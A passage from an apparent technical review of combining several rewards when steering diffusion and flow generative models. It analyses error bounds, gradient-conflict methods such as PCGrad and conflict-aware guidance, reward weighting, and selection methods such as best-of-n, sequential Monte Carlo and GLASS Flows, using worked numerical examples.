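- **Gradient misalignment:** G(G − 1)·μ²·∫ E[1 − cos φ] dt, where μ is the length of each reward's exact guidance, assumed equal for all rewards, and cos φ is the average cosine over all pairs.
- **Local approximation:** G times the single-reward bound of Feng and colleagues, integrated over time.

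The misalignment term grows roughly with the square of the number of rewards. It doesn't distinguish well between rewards that oppose each other and rewards that are merely unrelated, because many vectors can't all point in opposite directions. With G vectors of equal length, the average cosine is never below −1/(G − 1), so the factor multiplying μ² can't exceed G²:

| Rewards | All perpendicular | Greatest possible conflict |
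|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 |

The growth also assumes that each new reward keeps its full strength. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them shrinks μ roughly in proportion to 1/G, so the term stops growing with the square of G.

The start of the proof also has a problem. It bounds the final distance by the squared velocity error, added up over time. Standard bounds of this kind include a factor for how quickly neighbouring paths separate, which can be large. In the two-number flow, a tiny push across zero changes the final sample from +1 to −1.

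### Testing the misalignment term

The proof goes from the exact joint guidance to the sum of the exact separate fields, then to the approximate gradients. The misalignment term covers the first step. To obtain it, Yu and colleagues assume in a footnote that the length of the joint guidance equals the sum of the lengths of the separate fields. They also assume that the dot product of the joint guidance with the sum of the fields equals the squared length of that sum.

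These are strong assumptions. If two fields of length 1 point in opposite directions on a line, the joint guidance would have to have length 2 and point left or right, although nothing in the problem favours either side.

Two calculations with Gaussian endpoints, neither of them in the paper, show that the angle can be wrong in both directions. Take opposed linear rewards, r₁ = b·x and r₂ = −b·x, and let the endpoint have mean m and variance s². Then

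V₁ = bm + b²s²/2

V₂ = −bm + b²s²/2

V₁₂ = 0

The correction C is −b²s². For Gaussian data, s² depends on t but not on the noisy point, so C has no gradient. The separate fields cancel and the exact joint guidance is zero, so adding the fields causes no error, even though the angle is 180°, where the misalignment term is largest. Adding the fields also causes no error for linear rewards at any other angle, because C is then the constant b₁ᵀΣb₂, where Σ is the endpoint covariance.

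Adding the guidance fields of two rewards can make the guidance too strong even when their gradients are parallel and the misalignment term is zero. With two identical quadratic rewards, r₁ = r₂ = −(x − a)², an endpoint variance of 1 and a predicted endpoint 1 unit below the peak, each value function has a slope of 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67, so the slopes sum to 1.33. The combined reward is −2(x − a)², whose value function has a slope of only 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, so adding the fields makes the guidance two thirds too strong.

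Splitting up a single reward has the same effect. If someone divides −(x − a)² into n equal parts and adds their exact fields, the slope is 2/(1 + 2/n):

| Parts | Slope of the summed value functions |
|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.67 |
| Very many | 2.00 |

DPS uses the last value, which is the slope of the reward at the predicted endpoint. So the error can grow with the number of rewards even when they agree perfectly.

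The example with opposed linear rewards shows that the bound can be very loose, but it does not disprove the bound, because an upper bound may exceed the true error. The example with identical quadratic rewards contradicts the misalignment step, which implies zero error when the error is not zero. The complete bound may still hold in that case because its local approximation term is so loose.

Gradient guidance also doesn't need the intermediate step. It differentiates the total reward at the predicted endpoint, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the number of parts makes no difference. Feng and colleagues' single-reward bound applies directly to the total reward and doesn't include the angle between the parts.

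A wide angle therefore shows that two pushes largely cancel at that point, but not whether they should cancel or how far the summed guidance is from the exact field. It may still be a useful warning sign, because false equilibria between separate peaks do have opposed gradients. Yu and colleagues use it this way in their method, setting the weight of a learned correction according to the angle.

### Incompatible rewards and conflicts on the way

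Some pairs of rewards conflict because no realistic sample satisfies both. Other pairs can be satisfied together, but their gradients oppose each other before the sampler reaches a sample that satisfies both. The angle between the gradients can be wide in either case, but the two cases require different responses.

Suppose a model produces three pictures equally often, and represent them as points in a plane: A at (−3, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4). Reward r₁ gives 3 points to A and C, and r₂ gives 3 points to B and C, so picture C satisfies both. Now compare this with a model that can produce only A and B. At t = 0, the guidance is the same for every starting noise:

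| | Model with A, B and C | Model with A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact field for r₁ | (−1.39, 0.62) | (−2.72, 0) |
| Exact field for r₂ | (1.39, 0.62) | (2.72, 0) |
| Angle between them | 132° | 180° |
| Sum of the two fields | (0, 1.24) | (0, 0) |
| Exact joint guidance | (0, 2.30) | (0, 0) |

With only A and B, the rewards are incompatible, and the guidance correctly cancels completely. Both pictures have the same total reward, so the tilted distribution is the same as the model's own and no guidance is needed. With C available, about 91% of the tilted distribution should be C. The sideways pushes still correctly cancel, but the upward push is only about half as strong as it should be. This loss of driving force is smaller than Yu and colleagues' assumption implies, since the lengths of the separate fields add up to 3.04.

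The gradient approximation also does better here. If the rewards are linear and have the same values at the three pictures, multiplying their total gradient by the endpoint covariance gives (0, 2.67), even though the angle is wide.

Incompatible requirements also occur in the composition literature. *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores* (2025) includes a test with two rectangles that don't overlap, so no sample can be in both. Bradley and colleagues trained a model on scenes with one object each, so no training scene met two of their location conditions at once. When they combined conditions that required objects in several places, the results often contained no objects.

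If the rewards are finite, tilting can still favour the best available compromise, but getting a sample that satisfies all of them would require changing the rewards or the model.

Yu and colleagues' two-dimensional benchmark has both kinds of conflict. Two classifiers each label a sample 0 or 1. Some of the data are labelled [1, 0], but guiding towards that pair produces strongly conflicting gradients. None of the data are labelled [0, 1], and Yu and colleagues left that pair out of their tests. Their face-editing prompts are less clear-cut. A person can easily look sad and have curly hair, but the only compromise between "sad" and "happy" may be an ambiguous expression.

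Conflict can also appear and disappear during sampling. *Triadic Dynamics Aware Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2026) measured the angle between two kinds of guidance while enlarging images eightfold. One kept the result consistent with the small original, and the other steered it towards a text prompt. The cosine of the angle was negative in the early, noisy steps, so the two at first worked against each other, even though a sharp image can match both the small original and an accurate description.

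Other rewards for the same image show no clear relationship. *Z-Magic* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2025) guided a face generator with the positions of facial features and with a person's identity. The average cosine between the two gradients was close to zero, as it would be for random vectors, whose cosine in 49,152 dimensions is typically only about 0.005. These gradients are badly misaligned by Yu and colleagues' definition, but so are those of almost any two unrelated rewards for an image.

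Deng and colleagues argue that such conditions still depend on each other once the noisy image is known. If the image looks like van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, learning that the subject is sunflowers makes some styles much more likely than others. They therefore compute the guidance for one condition first, then the guidance for the other given the first. In terms of value functions, this splits V₁₂ into V₁ and the value function of r₂ for a model already tilted by r₁. The split is exact if both parts are exact.

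With their approximation of this split, the two gradients formed an obtuse angle. In their example of a face generated under three conditions, the approximation still reached lower losses on all three than simple addition did. The second gradient partly corrected the first, so in this case guidance was better with a wider angle.

A more direct way to check compatibility is to score a batch of unguided samples on both rewards. If some samples do well on both, the rewards are compatible, and better guidance could make such samples more common. If none do, the rewards may be incompatible, or samples that do well on both may be too rare to appear in the batch.

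## Methods for resolving conflicts between rewards

The simplest way to handle conflicting rewards is to decide in advance how much each one counts. The sampler then follows a single reward,

r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_G·r_G

and the methods for single-reward guidance apply unchanged. The ratio of the weights sets an exchange rate. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, a gain of one point on r₁ makes up for a loss of two points on r₂. The overall size of the weights sets how far samples may move from the model's own distribution.

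### What fixed weights can express

Some compromises are out of reach for any choice of weights. Suppose a model makes three pictures equally often, with these scores on two rewards:

| Picture | r₁ | r₂ | Share after tilting, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 42% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 42% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 16% |

No picture beats C on both rewards, so C is on the Pareto front, the set of samples that can't be improved on one reward without losing on another. But A and B average 5 on each reward, which is higher than C's scores, so no pair of positive weights raises C's share above the one third it had before tilting. Someone who wants C needs a different reward, such as the smaller of the two scores. Tilting by the smaller score gives C a share of 96%.

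People often don't know the right weights beforehand, so they try many and compare the results. Lu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Steer*, reduce the computation this takes by shifting the starting noise instead of guiding every step. They generate samples from a batch of random noise vectors, score them, and fit a simple model of how each reward depends on the noise. They then use the gradients of these models to find the few noise directions that affect the rewards most. They can reuse the stored gradients for any choice of weights, so a new sample needs only one shift and one ordinary run of the sampler.

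Lu and colleagues tested this on 47 design problems, adding some guidance late in sampling. Their method had the best average rank among generative methods by hypervolume, which is the volume of reward space that a set of solutions matches or beats. But the goal in these problems is to find designs better than any in the training data, so the ranking doesn't measure fidelity.

### Gradient surgery and minimum-norm directions

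Other methods change how the gradients combine at each step. The best known is PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), which *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced for training one network on several tasks. If two gradients are at most 90° apart, PCGrad adds them. Otherwise, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results.

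Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4), which are 127° apart and have a dot product of −3:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²)·g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.12·(−3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/|g₁|²)·g₁ = (−3, 4) + 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4)

The sampler then follows the sum, (0.64, 4.48).

Minimum-norm methods go further in protecting each reward. They look for the shortest vector of the form λ·g₁ + (1 − λ)·g₂, with λ between 0 and 1. Here that is (0.5, 0.5), with λ = 0.875. A small step along each combination changes the rewards at these rates:

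| Combination | Vector | r₁ | r₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | −2 | +22 | +20 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | +0.64 | +16 | +16.64 |
| Minimum norm | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The plain sum of the gradients lowers r₁ by 2 points and raises r₂ by 22, which is a good trade if the goal is the tilted distribution for r₁ + r₂. PCGrad and minimum-norm methods prevent the drop in r₁ because they are designed for a different goal, in which no reward may fall. When the gradients are exactly opposed, both methods give zero guidance, even if one reward matters far more than the other.

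Samplers have used minimum-norm directions mainly for design problems. *SPREAD* (2025) uses them with a diffusion model to find Pareto fronts, and notes that starting the classical method from many points does not by itself produce varied solutions. Lu and colleagues also offer a guidance option that combines the gradients so that, for a small enough step, no objective decreases. In imaging, *Semi-Supervised Flow Matching for Mosaiced and Panchromatic Fusion Imaging* (2026) combines a spatial and a spectral gradient in a way meant to keep either from dominating.

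### Why PCGrad does little for a sampler

For two gradients of equal length, PCGrad leaves the direction of their sum unchanged and multiplies its length by 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. Beyond 90° this factor lies between 1 and 2. If the gradients cancel, their sum remains zero after this scaling, so PCGrad can't move a sample out of such a false equilibrium.

The extra length may help or hurt. In the earlier example with three pictures at (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), the exact joint guidance at t = 0 is an upward push of 2.30. Adding the two exact fields gives 1.24, and PCGrad raises this to 2.07, which is much closer to the correct push. But practical samplers use approximate gradients, whose sum is 2.67 and so already too large. PCGrad raises that to 4.45, nearly twice the correct push.

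Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue for PCGrad in cases where the gradients conflict and differ greatly in length, the loss is sharply curved and the step is fairly large. They don't consider conflict harmful in itself. They prove that for two convex losses PCGrad reaches either the optimum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in training because random batches make the gradients noisy, but a deterministic sampler doesn't have this noise.

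Yu and colleagues, who developed conflict-aware additive guidance, give another reason why PCGrad transfers badly from training to sampling. Training makes thousands of updates to the same weights, so later updates can make up for a weak one, whereas a sampler passes through each noise level only once. Later steps can still change the sample, but by then much of its layout has settled. They also object that PCGrad leaves gradients unchanged when the angle between them is below 90°, although guidance that loses length at such angles isn't necessarily wrong.

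In a two-dimensional test with conflicting classifiers, PCGrad raised the share of samples near the correct cluster only from 71.7% to 75.2%. In a cube-stacking robot task, it reduced the success rate from 12% to zero.

Several variants exist for training. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes Gradient Vaccine, which also adjusts gradients less than 90° apart. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and, in practice, relies on projecting the gradients in random order.

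### Conflict-aware additive guidance

Yu and colleagues keep the cheap gradient where the rewards agree and replace it with learned guidance where they conflict. At each noisy point, the sampler computes the gradient gⱼ of every reward at the predicted endpoint and then a conflict score:

score = 1 − (average cosine over all pairs of gradients)

For two rewards, the score is 0 if the gradients are parallel, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposed. The method maps the score to a weight c between 0 and 1 and blends two kinds of guidance:

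g = (1 − c)·(g₁ + … + g_G) + c·∇V̂(xₜ, t)

V̂ is a small network that predicts the final reward from a noisy point. It learns from the sampler's own runs, called rollouts:

1. Generate samples with the current guidance, and store the noisy points along the way.
2. Score each finished sample with the total reward r(x₁).
3. Keep only the noisy points whose weight c exceeds a threshold τ.
4. Train V̂ to predict r(x₁) from those points by minimising the squared error.
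5. Repeat with the updated guidance.

Yu and colleagues train the network to predict the final reward, which is a fixed target. They avoid a standard alternative in reinforcement learning, training the network to match its own prediction one step later, because it can diverge. They also found that the network should output a single number, whose gradient gives the guidance. A network trained to output the guidance vector directly failed to correct the drift.

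The threshold restricts which points the network trains on, but the learned guidance still has some weight at every point. With τ = 0.2, up to a fifth of the guidance at a low-conflict point can come from a network that never trained on such points. Unrelated image rewards also get a conflict score of about 1, because their gradients are nearly perpendicular.

Training can use many more samples than the user wants to generate. In the two-dimensional test, Yu and colleagues stopped training once the share of conflicted samples fell below a chosen level:

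| Stop when conflicted share is below | Training trajectories | Samples near the correct cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No learned guidance | 0 | 71.7% |
| 10% | 180,000 | 83.7% |
| 5% | 1.57 million | 93.8% |
| 0% | 10.24 million | 94.4% |

The evaluation used 10,000 samples, so the 5% setting used more than 150 training trajectories per evaluated sample. Trajectories take little compute in two dimensions. For face editing, training took about 20 minutes, and each new combination of rewards requires retraining.

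### Conflicting ablations

Yu and colleagues compared plain gradient guidance, guidance with only the learned correction added, and the full method, which also includes the conflict weight. They measured constraint satisfaction, the average probability that the steering classifiers assign to the requested labels. According to their text, the correction alone raised it by 0.5 percentage points in the two-dimensional test, and the conflict weight raised it by 9.8. But the caption of the figure for this experiment says that the correction alone lowered constraint satisfaction, because it made unnecessary changes where the rewards barely conflicted.

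The ablation results also differ from the main results. In the maze-planning ablation, the two additions raised the success rate by 5 and 9 points, but the main results show gains of at least 19 points in every setting. For face editing, LPIPS (a measure of how much an image has changed) improved in the ablation but got slightly worse in the main results. The conflict weight may well be the more important part, but these figures can't show by how much.

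The threshold τ has a clearer effect. Constraint satisfaction was about 94% for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, but fell to 68.4% at τ = 0, where the network trained on all points. At τ = 0.8, the network had too little training. It would be odd for training on more points to hurt this much if the network were learning the right quantity.

### What the value network learns

With its squared-error loss, V̂ learns the expected reward

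E[r(x₁) | xₜ], with x₁ generated by the guided sampler

while the exact guidance field uses

V(xₜ, t) = log E[exp(r(x₁)) | xₜ], with x₁ from the original model

Yu and colleagues justify the change by assuming that the reward varies little among the possible endpoints. They also omit the factor (1 − t)/t that turns the gradient of V into a velocity.

Their sampler is deterministic, so each noisy point has only one guided endpoint, and V̂ is the reward at that endpoint. In the two-number example, a perfect V̂ trained on unguided samples therefore has the same fault as the flow map, a gradient that is zero everywhere except at zero, where the endpoint switches from −1 to +1. A real network would smooth the jump and so give some guidance near zero, but the amount would depend on how the network fits the jump.

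In the Gaussian example, suppose the network is perfect, the sampler uses it everywhere, and the rollouts have continued until the guidance no longer changes. For data with mean 0 and variance 1, guidance then multiplies each sample's distance from the target by 1/√(1 + 2πλ). With the target at 3 and λ = 1, the samples have mean 1.89 and variance 0.14 instead of the correct 2 and 0.33. The mean is close, but the variance is less than half the correct value, and more training wouldn't fix this.

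The two-dimensional test shows signs of the same problem. It measures fidelity as the share of samples within two standard deviations of the centre of a correct cluster. Yu and colleagues treat a higher share as better, but exact samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian fall within that distance only 86.5% of the time. The clusters are far apart, so classifiers that separate them should hardly change this figure. Plain guidance scores only 71.7% because many samples stray. Conflict-aware guidance scores 93.8%, and if its samples formed a centred Gaussian, their variance would be about 28% too small.

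For a pair of labels that caused little conflict, extra training also raised the share from 88.7% to 94.1%, further from the exact value. The method stops most samples from straying, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it comes close to exact guidance. It behaves more like a search for high reward that starts from the model's samples.

### Weights that change during sampling

Conflicts can appear and disappear as the noise decreases, which is a reason to vary the weights during sampling. *Triadic Dynamics Aware Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* adjusts schedules for two kinds of guidance and for the noise added at each step. Stronger guidance of either kind turned the sampler away from denser regions, while more noise tended to turn it back toward them.

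*RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights based on the prompt and the sample's progress. The method can both edit and generate images. A language model first splits the prompt into separate tasks, such as removing a cap and adding sunglasses. Six kinds of reward then score the decoded image on how well it matches the text, whether the changes are in the right place, whether the right objects are present, and whether people would like the result. One of these rewards comes from a model that answers questions about the image.

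The method standardises each reward by its running average and spread, so that different scales don't decide the outcome. Leaving aside an earlier step that combines the scores for separate tasks, the weight of reward i is

wᵢ ∝ exp(β·(τᵢ + a·δᵢ + b·hᵢ(t)))

where the weights sum to one. Here τᵢ depends on whether the prompt asks to add, remove or restyle something, and hᵢ(t) can favour location early and meaning later. The term δᵢ is the amount by which the reward fell in the last step, or zero if it rose. For two otherwise equal rewards, a fall with β·a·δ = 1 raises the weight of the falling reward from 0.50 to 0.73. This protects rewards that are losing out, as PCGrad does, but without comparing gradients.

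Each step also adds random noise and, in editing, a pull towards the source image. Susladkar and colleagues describe the procedure as Langevin dynamics, a random process that moves samples towards higher density while added noise keeps them spread out. They say it targets a tilted distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the changing weights, because the weights depend on earlier steps and so no single reward defines the target.

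On PIE-Bench, a test of image editing, RewardFlow had a text-match score of 29.44 with the image model Flux, compared with 28.21 for the best earlier method. It also preserved the structure of the source better. An ablation with another model, Qwen Image, removed one part at a time:

| Version | Change in structure (lower is better) | Text match |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.64 | 29.78 |
| Fixed reward weights | 8.47 | 29.02 |
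| Prompt not split into tasks | 9.03 | 27.45 |
| Fixed step size | 9.15 | 28.32 |
| No pull towards the source | 9.56 | 27.98 |

Adaptive weighting mattered least by these two measures. Removing the pull towards the source worsened both the text match and the structure, so fidelity and text alignment did not compete in this case. The full method's score on another measure, pixel error, differs between the main results and the ablation (23.57 in one, 33.57 in the other).

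With only the overall text-match reward, Susladkar and colleagues got a text score of 19.33 and a change in structure of 11.23. Both improved with each reward they added, up to all six. This is consistent with the error bound from Yu and colleagues because the weights here sum to one. The rewards are also designed to complement each other.

RewardFlow also improved the generation of new images. On T2I-CompBench, which tests prompts with several objects and attributes, it raised Flux's score for colours from 0.75 to 0.88 and for complex prompts from 0.47 to 0.57. ReNO, which optimises the starting noise, reached 0.81 for colours and 0.49 for complex prompts. Some of RewardFlow's gain may come from steering with text-matching and question-answering models similar to those used for evaluation.

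### Saving queries when rewards have no gradient

Some rewards give only a score, with no gradient. An example is how small a file an image compresses to. A sampler can still estimate a direction by trying N random changes zₙ to the next noisy image and averaging them, weighted by the reward f:

direction ≈ (1/(N·√β))·Σ f(μ + √β·zₙ)·zₙ

where μ is the next image without added noise and β is the noise variance. This requires N reward queries at every step for every reward, and users who want to compare trade-offs have to repeat the process for each set of weights. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

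Yao, Pan and colleagues reduce the number of reward queries in *Sample Reward Soups* (2026). They start every combination of rewards from the same noise. In the early steps, they query the rewards only for the samples that follow a single reward, and mix the resulting directions to steer all the other combinations. The noisy images are still close enough to share scores, and a correction term accounts for some of the distance between them. Later the images diverge, so the method queries the rewards separately for each combination.

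With 50 steps, 30 queries per reward at each step, two rewards and 11 combinations, the ordinary method needs 30,000 queries per prompt. Sharing during the first 20 steps reduces this to 19,200.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, Yao and colleagues reached the same hypervolume with 1.8 times fewer queries when they paired an aesthetic score with either compressibility or PickScore. With HPSv2, another preference model, they needed 2.7 times fewer. Sharing for more than 20 steps saved more queries but gave worse trade-offs. Mixed directions were still much better than leaving the early steps unguided.

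The method saves queries only when the user compares many combinations. A user who already knows the weights needs as many queries as before. The method also doesn't resolve conflicts, since it only approximates weighted-sum guidance.

### Blending fine-tuned models

Another way to offer many trade-offs is to fine-tune the model separately for each reward and mix the results later. An earlier method, rewarded soups, averages the weights of the fine-tuned networks. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes the sampling steps of the fine-tuned models, in proportions the user chooses for each image. A second version lets the user adjust how close the samples stay to the original model, and a third approximates the mixture without extra computation during sampling. Cheng and colleagues report that the blends closely match or exceed models fine-tuned specifically for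 the chosen trade-off.

If fine-tuning were perfect, the model for reward j would have velocity v + gⱼ, where gⱼ is the exact guidance for that reward. Averaging two such models gives v + (g₁ + g₂)/2, so blending exact velocities leaves the same gap as adding exact guidance fields. In the two-number example with opposite rewards, the average guidance at 0.2 is −0.41 instead of zero.

Mixing the steps of two full models also roughly doubles the network evaluations.

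## Steering by drawing, weighting and selecting many samples

Gradient surgery, learned corrections and adaptive weights are all ways to improve the direction in which a single sample is pushed. A sampler can also generate several samples and use the rewards only to choose among them. Selection needs no reward gradients, and every sample still comes from the frozen model's steps, but much of the computation goes into discarded samples.

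### Best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n samples independently, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can only keep a sample that was drawn, so it makes any kind of sample at most n times as common as it is in the model's output. If one in a million of a model's images is badly broken, at most eight in a million best-of-8 images are badly broken, even if the reward model gives such images its top score.

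Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the rewards, so its results don't follow the tilted distribution. In the earlier landscape example, 10% of the model's pictures show night. Best-of-4 returns a night scene 34% of the time and best-of-16 81% of the time, whether the reward for night is 2 or 6. Tilting raises the share of night scenes to 45% for a reward of 2 and 98% for a reward of 6.

Importance sampling also draws n samples, but it uses the size of the rewards, picking one sample at random with probability proportional to exp(r). As n grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution. With few draws, it stays too close to the unsteered model. If night scenes have a reward of 2, four draws give a night scene only 25% of the time, compared with 45% under the tilted distribution, mainly because two thirds of the batches contain no night scene.

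### One round of sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-n and importance sampling finish every sample before scoring any of them. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) scores the samples along the way, drops unpromising ones and copies promising ones. It moves k samples, called particles, forward together and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a next position for each particle by taking a random step with the model's sampler.
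2. Weight each particle by exp(new estimate − old estimate), where the estimates are forecasts of its final reward. The usual forecast is the reward of the predicted endpoint.
3. Resample by drawing k particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Here is one round with four particles:

| Particle | Old estimate | New estimate | Weight | Probability per draw | Expected copies |
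|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.72 | 47% | 1.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.37 | 6% | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 29% | 1.1 |

A typical draw keeps two copies of A and one each of B and D, and drops C. B has the highest estimate but gets less than one copy on average, because earlier rounds already gave it extra copies for those 2 points. B is dropped entirely 46% of the time.

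When each step's weight is the exponential of the change in estimated reward, the product of a particle's weights is exp(final reward − first estimate), because the intermediate estimates cancel. The first estimate is the same for every particle, since pure noise carries no information about the endpoint. The overall weight is therefore proportional to exp(r(x₁)), as tilting requires.

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call this approach Feynman-Kac steering, after a formula linking weighted random paths to differential equations. With any weights whose product is proportional to exp(r(x₁)), the particles approach the tilted distribution as k grows. Poor intermediate estimates don't change that limit, but they increase the number of particles needed to get near it. The best intermediate estimate is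 the value function V, which makes the weights as even as possible.

The proposals can also include gradient guidance. Each weight is then multiplied by the probability of the step under the unguided sampler divided by its probability under the guided one. With enough particles, this factor corrects for any errors in the guidance.

### How the weights collapse

With a finite number of particles, one or two may end up with nearly all the weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed in 2018 that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. In the Gaussian example with its target at 3, the divergence is 2.22, so about nine samples are enough. Divergences of independent coordinates add up, so ten such coordinates have a divergence of 22.2 and need about four billion samples.

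Selection can work for images, even though an image has tens of thousands of coordinates, because its difficulty depends on how far the reward moves the distribution. A preference for night scenes moves the distribution very little, however many pixels there are.

SMC can spread a large change over many rounds, each needing only a modest number of particles if the intermediate estimates are good. The particles can still collapse by losing variety, because every round drops some and copies others. After enough rounds, they may all descend from one early particle. SVDD, a related method from 2024, goes further by drawing several candidates at every step and continuing only from the best one.

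### Feynman-Kac steering on images and text

Singhal and colleagues tested four Stable Diffusion models with ImageReward as the reward. They ran four particles for 100 steps, resampled every 20 steps and kept the particle with the highest reward at the end. The GenEval scores were:

| Model | One sample | Best-of-4 | Feynman-Kac, four particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
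| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Choosing the best of four samples (best-of-4) alone accounts for 77% to 97% of the improvement, depending on the model. Steered Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) beat a single sample from SDXL (2.6 billion) and took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.5 for SDXL. But best-of-4 with the smaller model also beat SDXL.

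These runs weren't close to sampling from the tilted distribution either. Singhal and colleagues multiplied ImageReward by 10, so a lead of 0.3 points gave a particle 20 times the weight. They also kept the best final particle, which adds a best-of-n step. Finally, they based the weight on the highest reward estimate a particle had reached so far, instead of the difference between estimates. This change improved GenEval scores but made the particles less varied.

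On Stable Diffusion 1.5, selecting among four particles without gradients was faster than gradient guidance (8.1 versus 20 seconds per image) and scored higher on GenEval (0.54 versus 0.45). Combining the two methods took 55 seconds and raised GenEval only to 0.56, though ImageReward rose from 0.90 to 1.29.

Scoring samples during generation helps much more when the desired property is rare. As a test of harmful behaviour, Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a diffusion model that writes text, towards toxic language. A classifier that they didn't use for steering labelled 1.9% of the unsteered texts toxic. Best-of-8 raised this to 10.8%, and Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles raised it to 48.3%. Averaging exp(r) over several possible endpoints gave better intermediate estimates and raised the rate to 51.7%.

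### GLASS Flows

Resampling is useful only if copies of a particle become different samples. Most large flow models sample by solving an ODE, so two copies would follow the same path and end as the same image. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) describes Feynman-Kac steering for flow models with either ODE or SDE steps, but only the SDE steps separate the copies. SDE sampling needs more steps to reach the same quality.

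*GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses an ODE to take random steps. To move from xₜ to a random point at a later time, it draws fresh noise and transforms it into that point with a second, inner flow. This noise is the only source of randomness, and the path from it is smooth. The frozen model can provide the inner flow's velocity, which depends on xₜ, without further training.

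The derivation treats noisy points as measurements. On the straight path, dividing xₜ by t gives the endpoint plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation (1 − t)/t. The inner point provides another measurement of the same endpoint, once the sampler subtracts the part of it that comes from xₜ. An average of the two, with more weight on the less noisy one, contains everything they reveal about the endpoint. This average has the same form as an ordinary noisy point at some later time t*, which the network can already handle. One inner step works as follows:

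1. Combine xₜ and the current inner point into one measurement, and find the time t* with the same noise level.
2. Run the frozen model at t* to get the predicted endpoint.
3. Convert the predicted endpoint into a velocity, and move the inner point a short way along it.

In the two-number example, the point 0.2 at t = 0.5 gives a measurement of 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 1. If the inner point gives −0.2 with the same noise level, the two measurements average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.71, which corresponds to t* = 0.59. Multiplying the average by t* gives the network's input, 0.059. A perfect network then returns 0.20, which is the correct average endpoint given both measurements.

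The user can choose the correlation ρ between the noise in xₜ and the noise in the new point. One time-varying choice of ρ reproduces the standard SDE transition. Every choice preserves the model's distribution if the network is perfect and the steps are small. A run with K random transitions of M inner steps each uses K × M network evaluations. With 50 evaluations on FLUX, the standard SDE gave blurry images, while GLASS Flows with six transition points matched the ODE on GenEval.

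Holderrieth and colleagues then used these transitions for Feynman-Kac steering on FLUX. Every steered method had eight particles and 400 network evaluations, compared with 50 for a single image. With ImageReward as the reward, the results were:

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| One ODE sample | 0.88 | 0.632 |
| Best-of-8, SDE | 1.16 | 0.653 |
| Best-of-8, ODE | 1.31 | 0.718 |
| Feynman-Kac, SDE | 1.19 | 0.638 |
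| Feynman-Kac, GLASS with the standard transition | 1.37 | 0.682 |
| Feynman-Kac, GLASS with ρ = 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.743 |

Feynman-Kac steering with SDE steps did worse than plain best-of-8 with the ODE, and the same was true with two of the three other rewards. The exception was CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. With CLIP as the reward, SDE steering reached a higher CLIP score than best-of-8 (39.0 against 38.5) but a lower GenEval score (0.641 against 0.706).

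GLASS Flows with ρ = 0.4 beat best-of-8 on all four rewards and on GenEval each time, by 0.5 to 2.9 points out of 100. Best-of-8 had gained 6 to 9 points over a single sample. With the standard transition, GLASS steering also beat best-of-8 on all four rewards, but its GenEval scores were lower, some slightly and some clearly. The improvement in prompt following therefore depended on ρ. Holderrieth and colleagues chose its value after comparing several on FLUX, and they expect the best value to differ for other models.

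### Choosing between separate clusters

Gradient guidance may have trouble moving samples from one cluster of data to another, which is where selection has its clearest theoretical advantage. Dandapanthula and Boffi study data that form two equally common Gaussian clusters, or modes, centred at −μ and +μ. The reward is 0 for positive numbers and −R for negative ones. They prove that the probability of ending on the positive side is

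- 1/(1 + e^(−R)) for the tilted distribution
- 1/2 for plug-in guidance, with any finite number of particles
- 1 − 2^(−n) for the best of n guided samples

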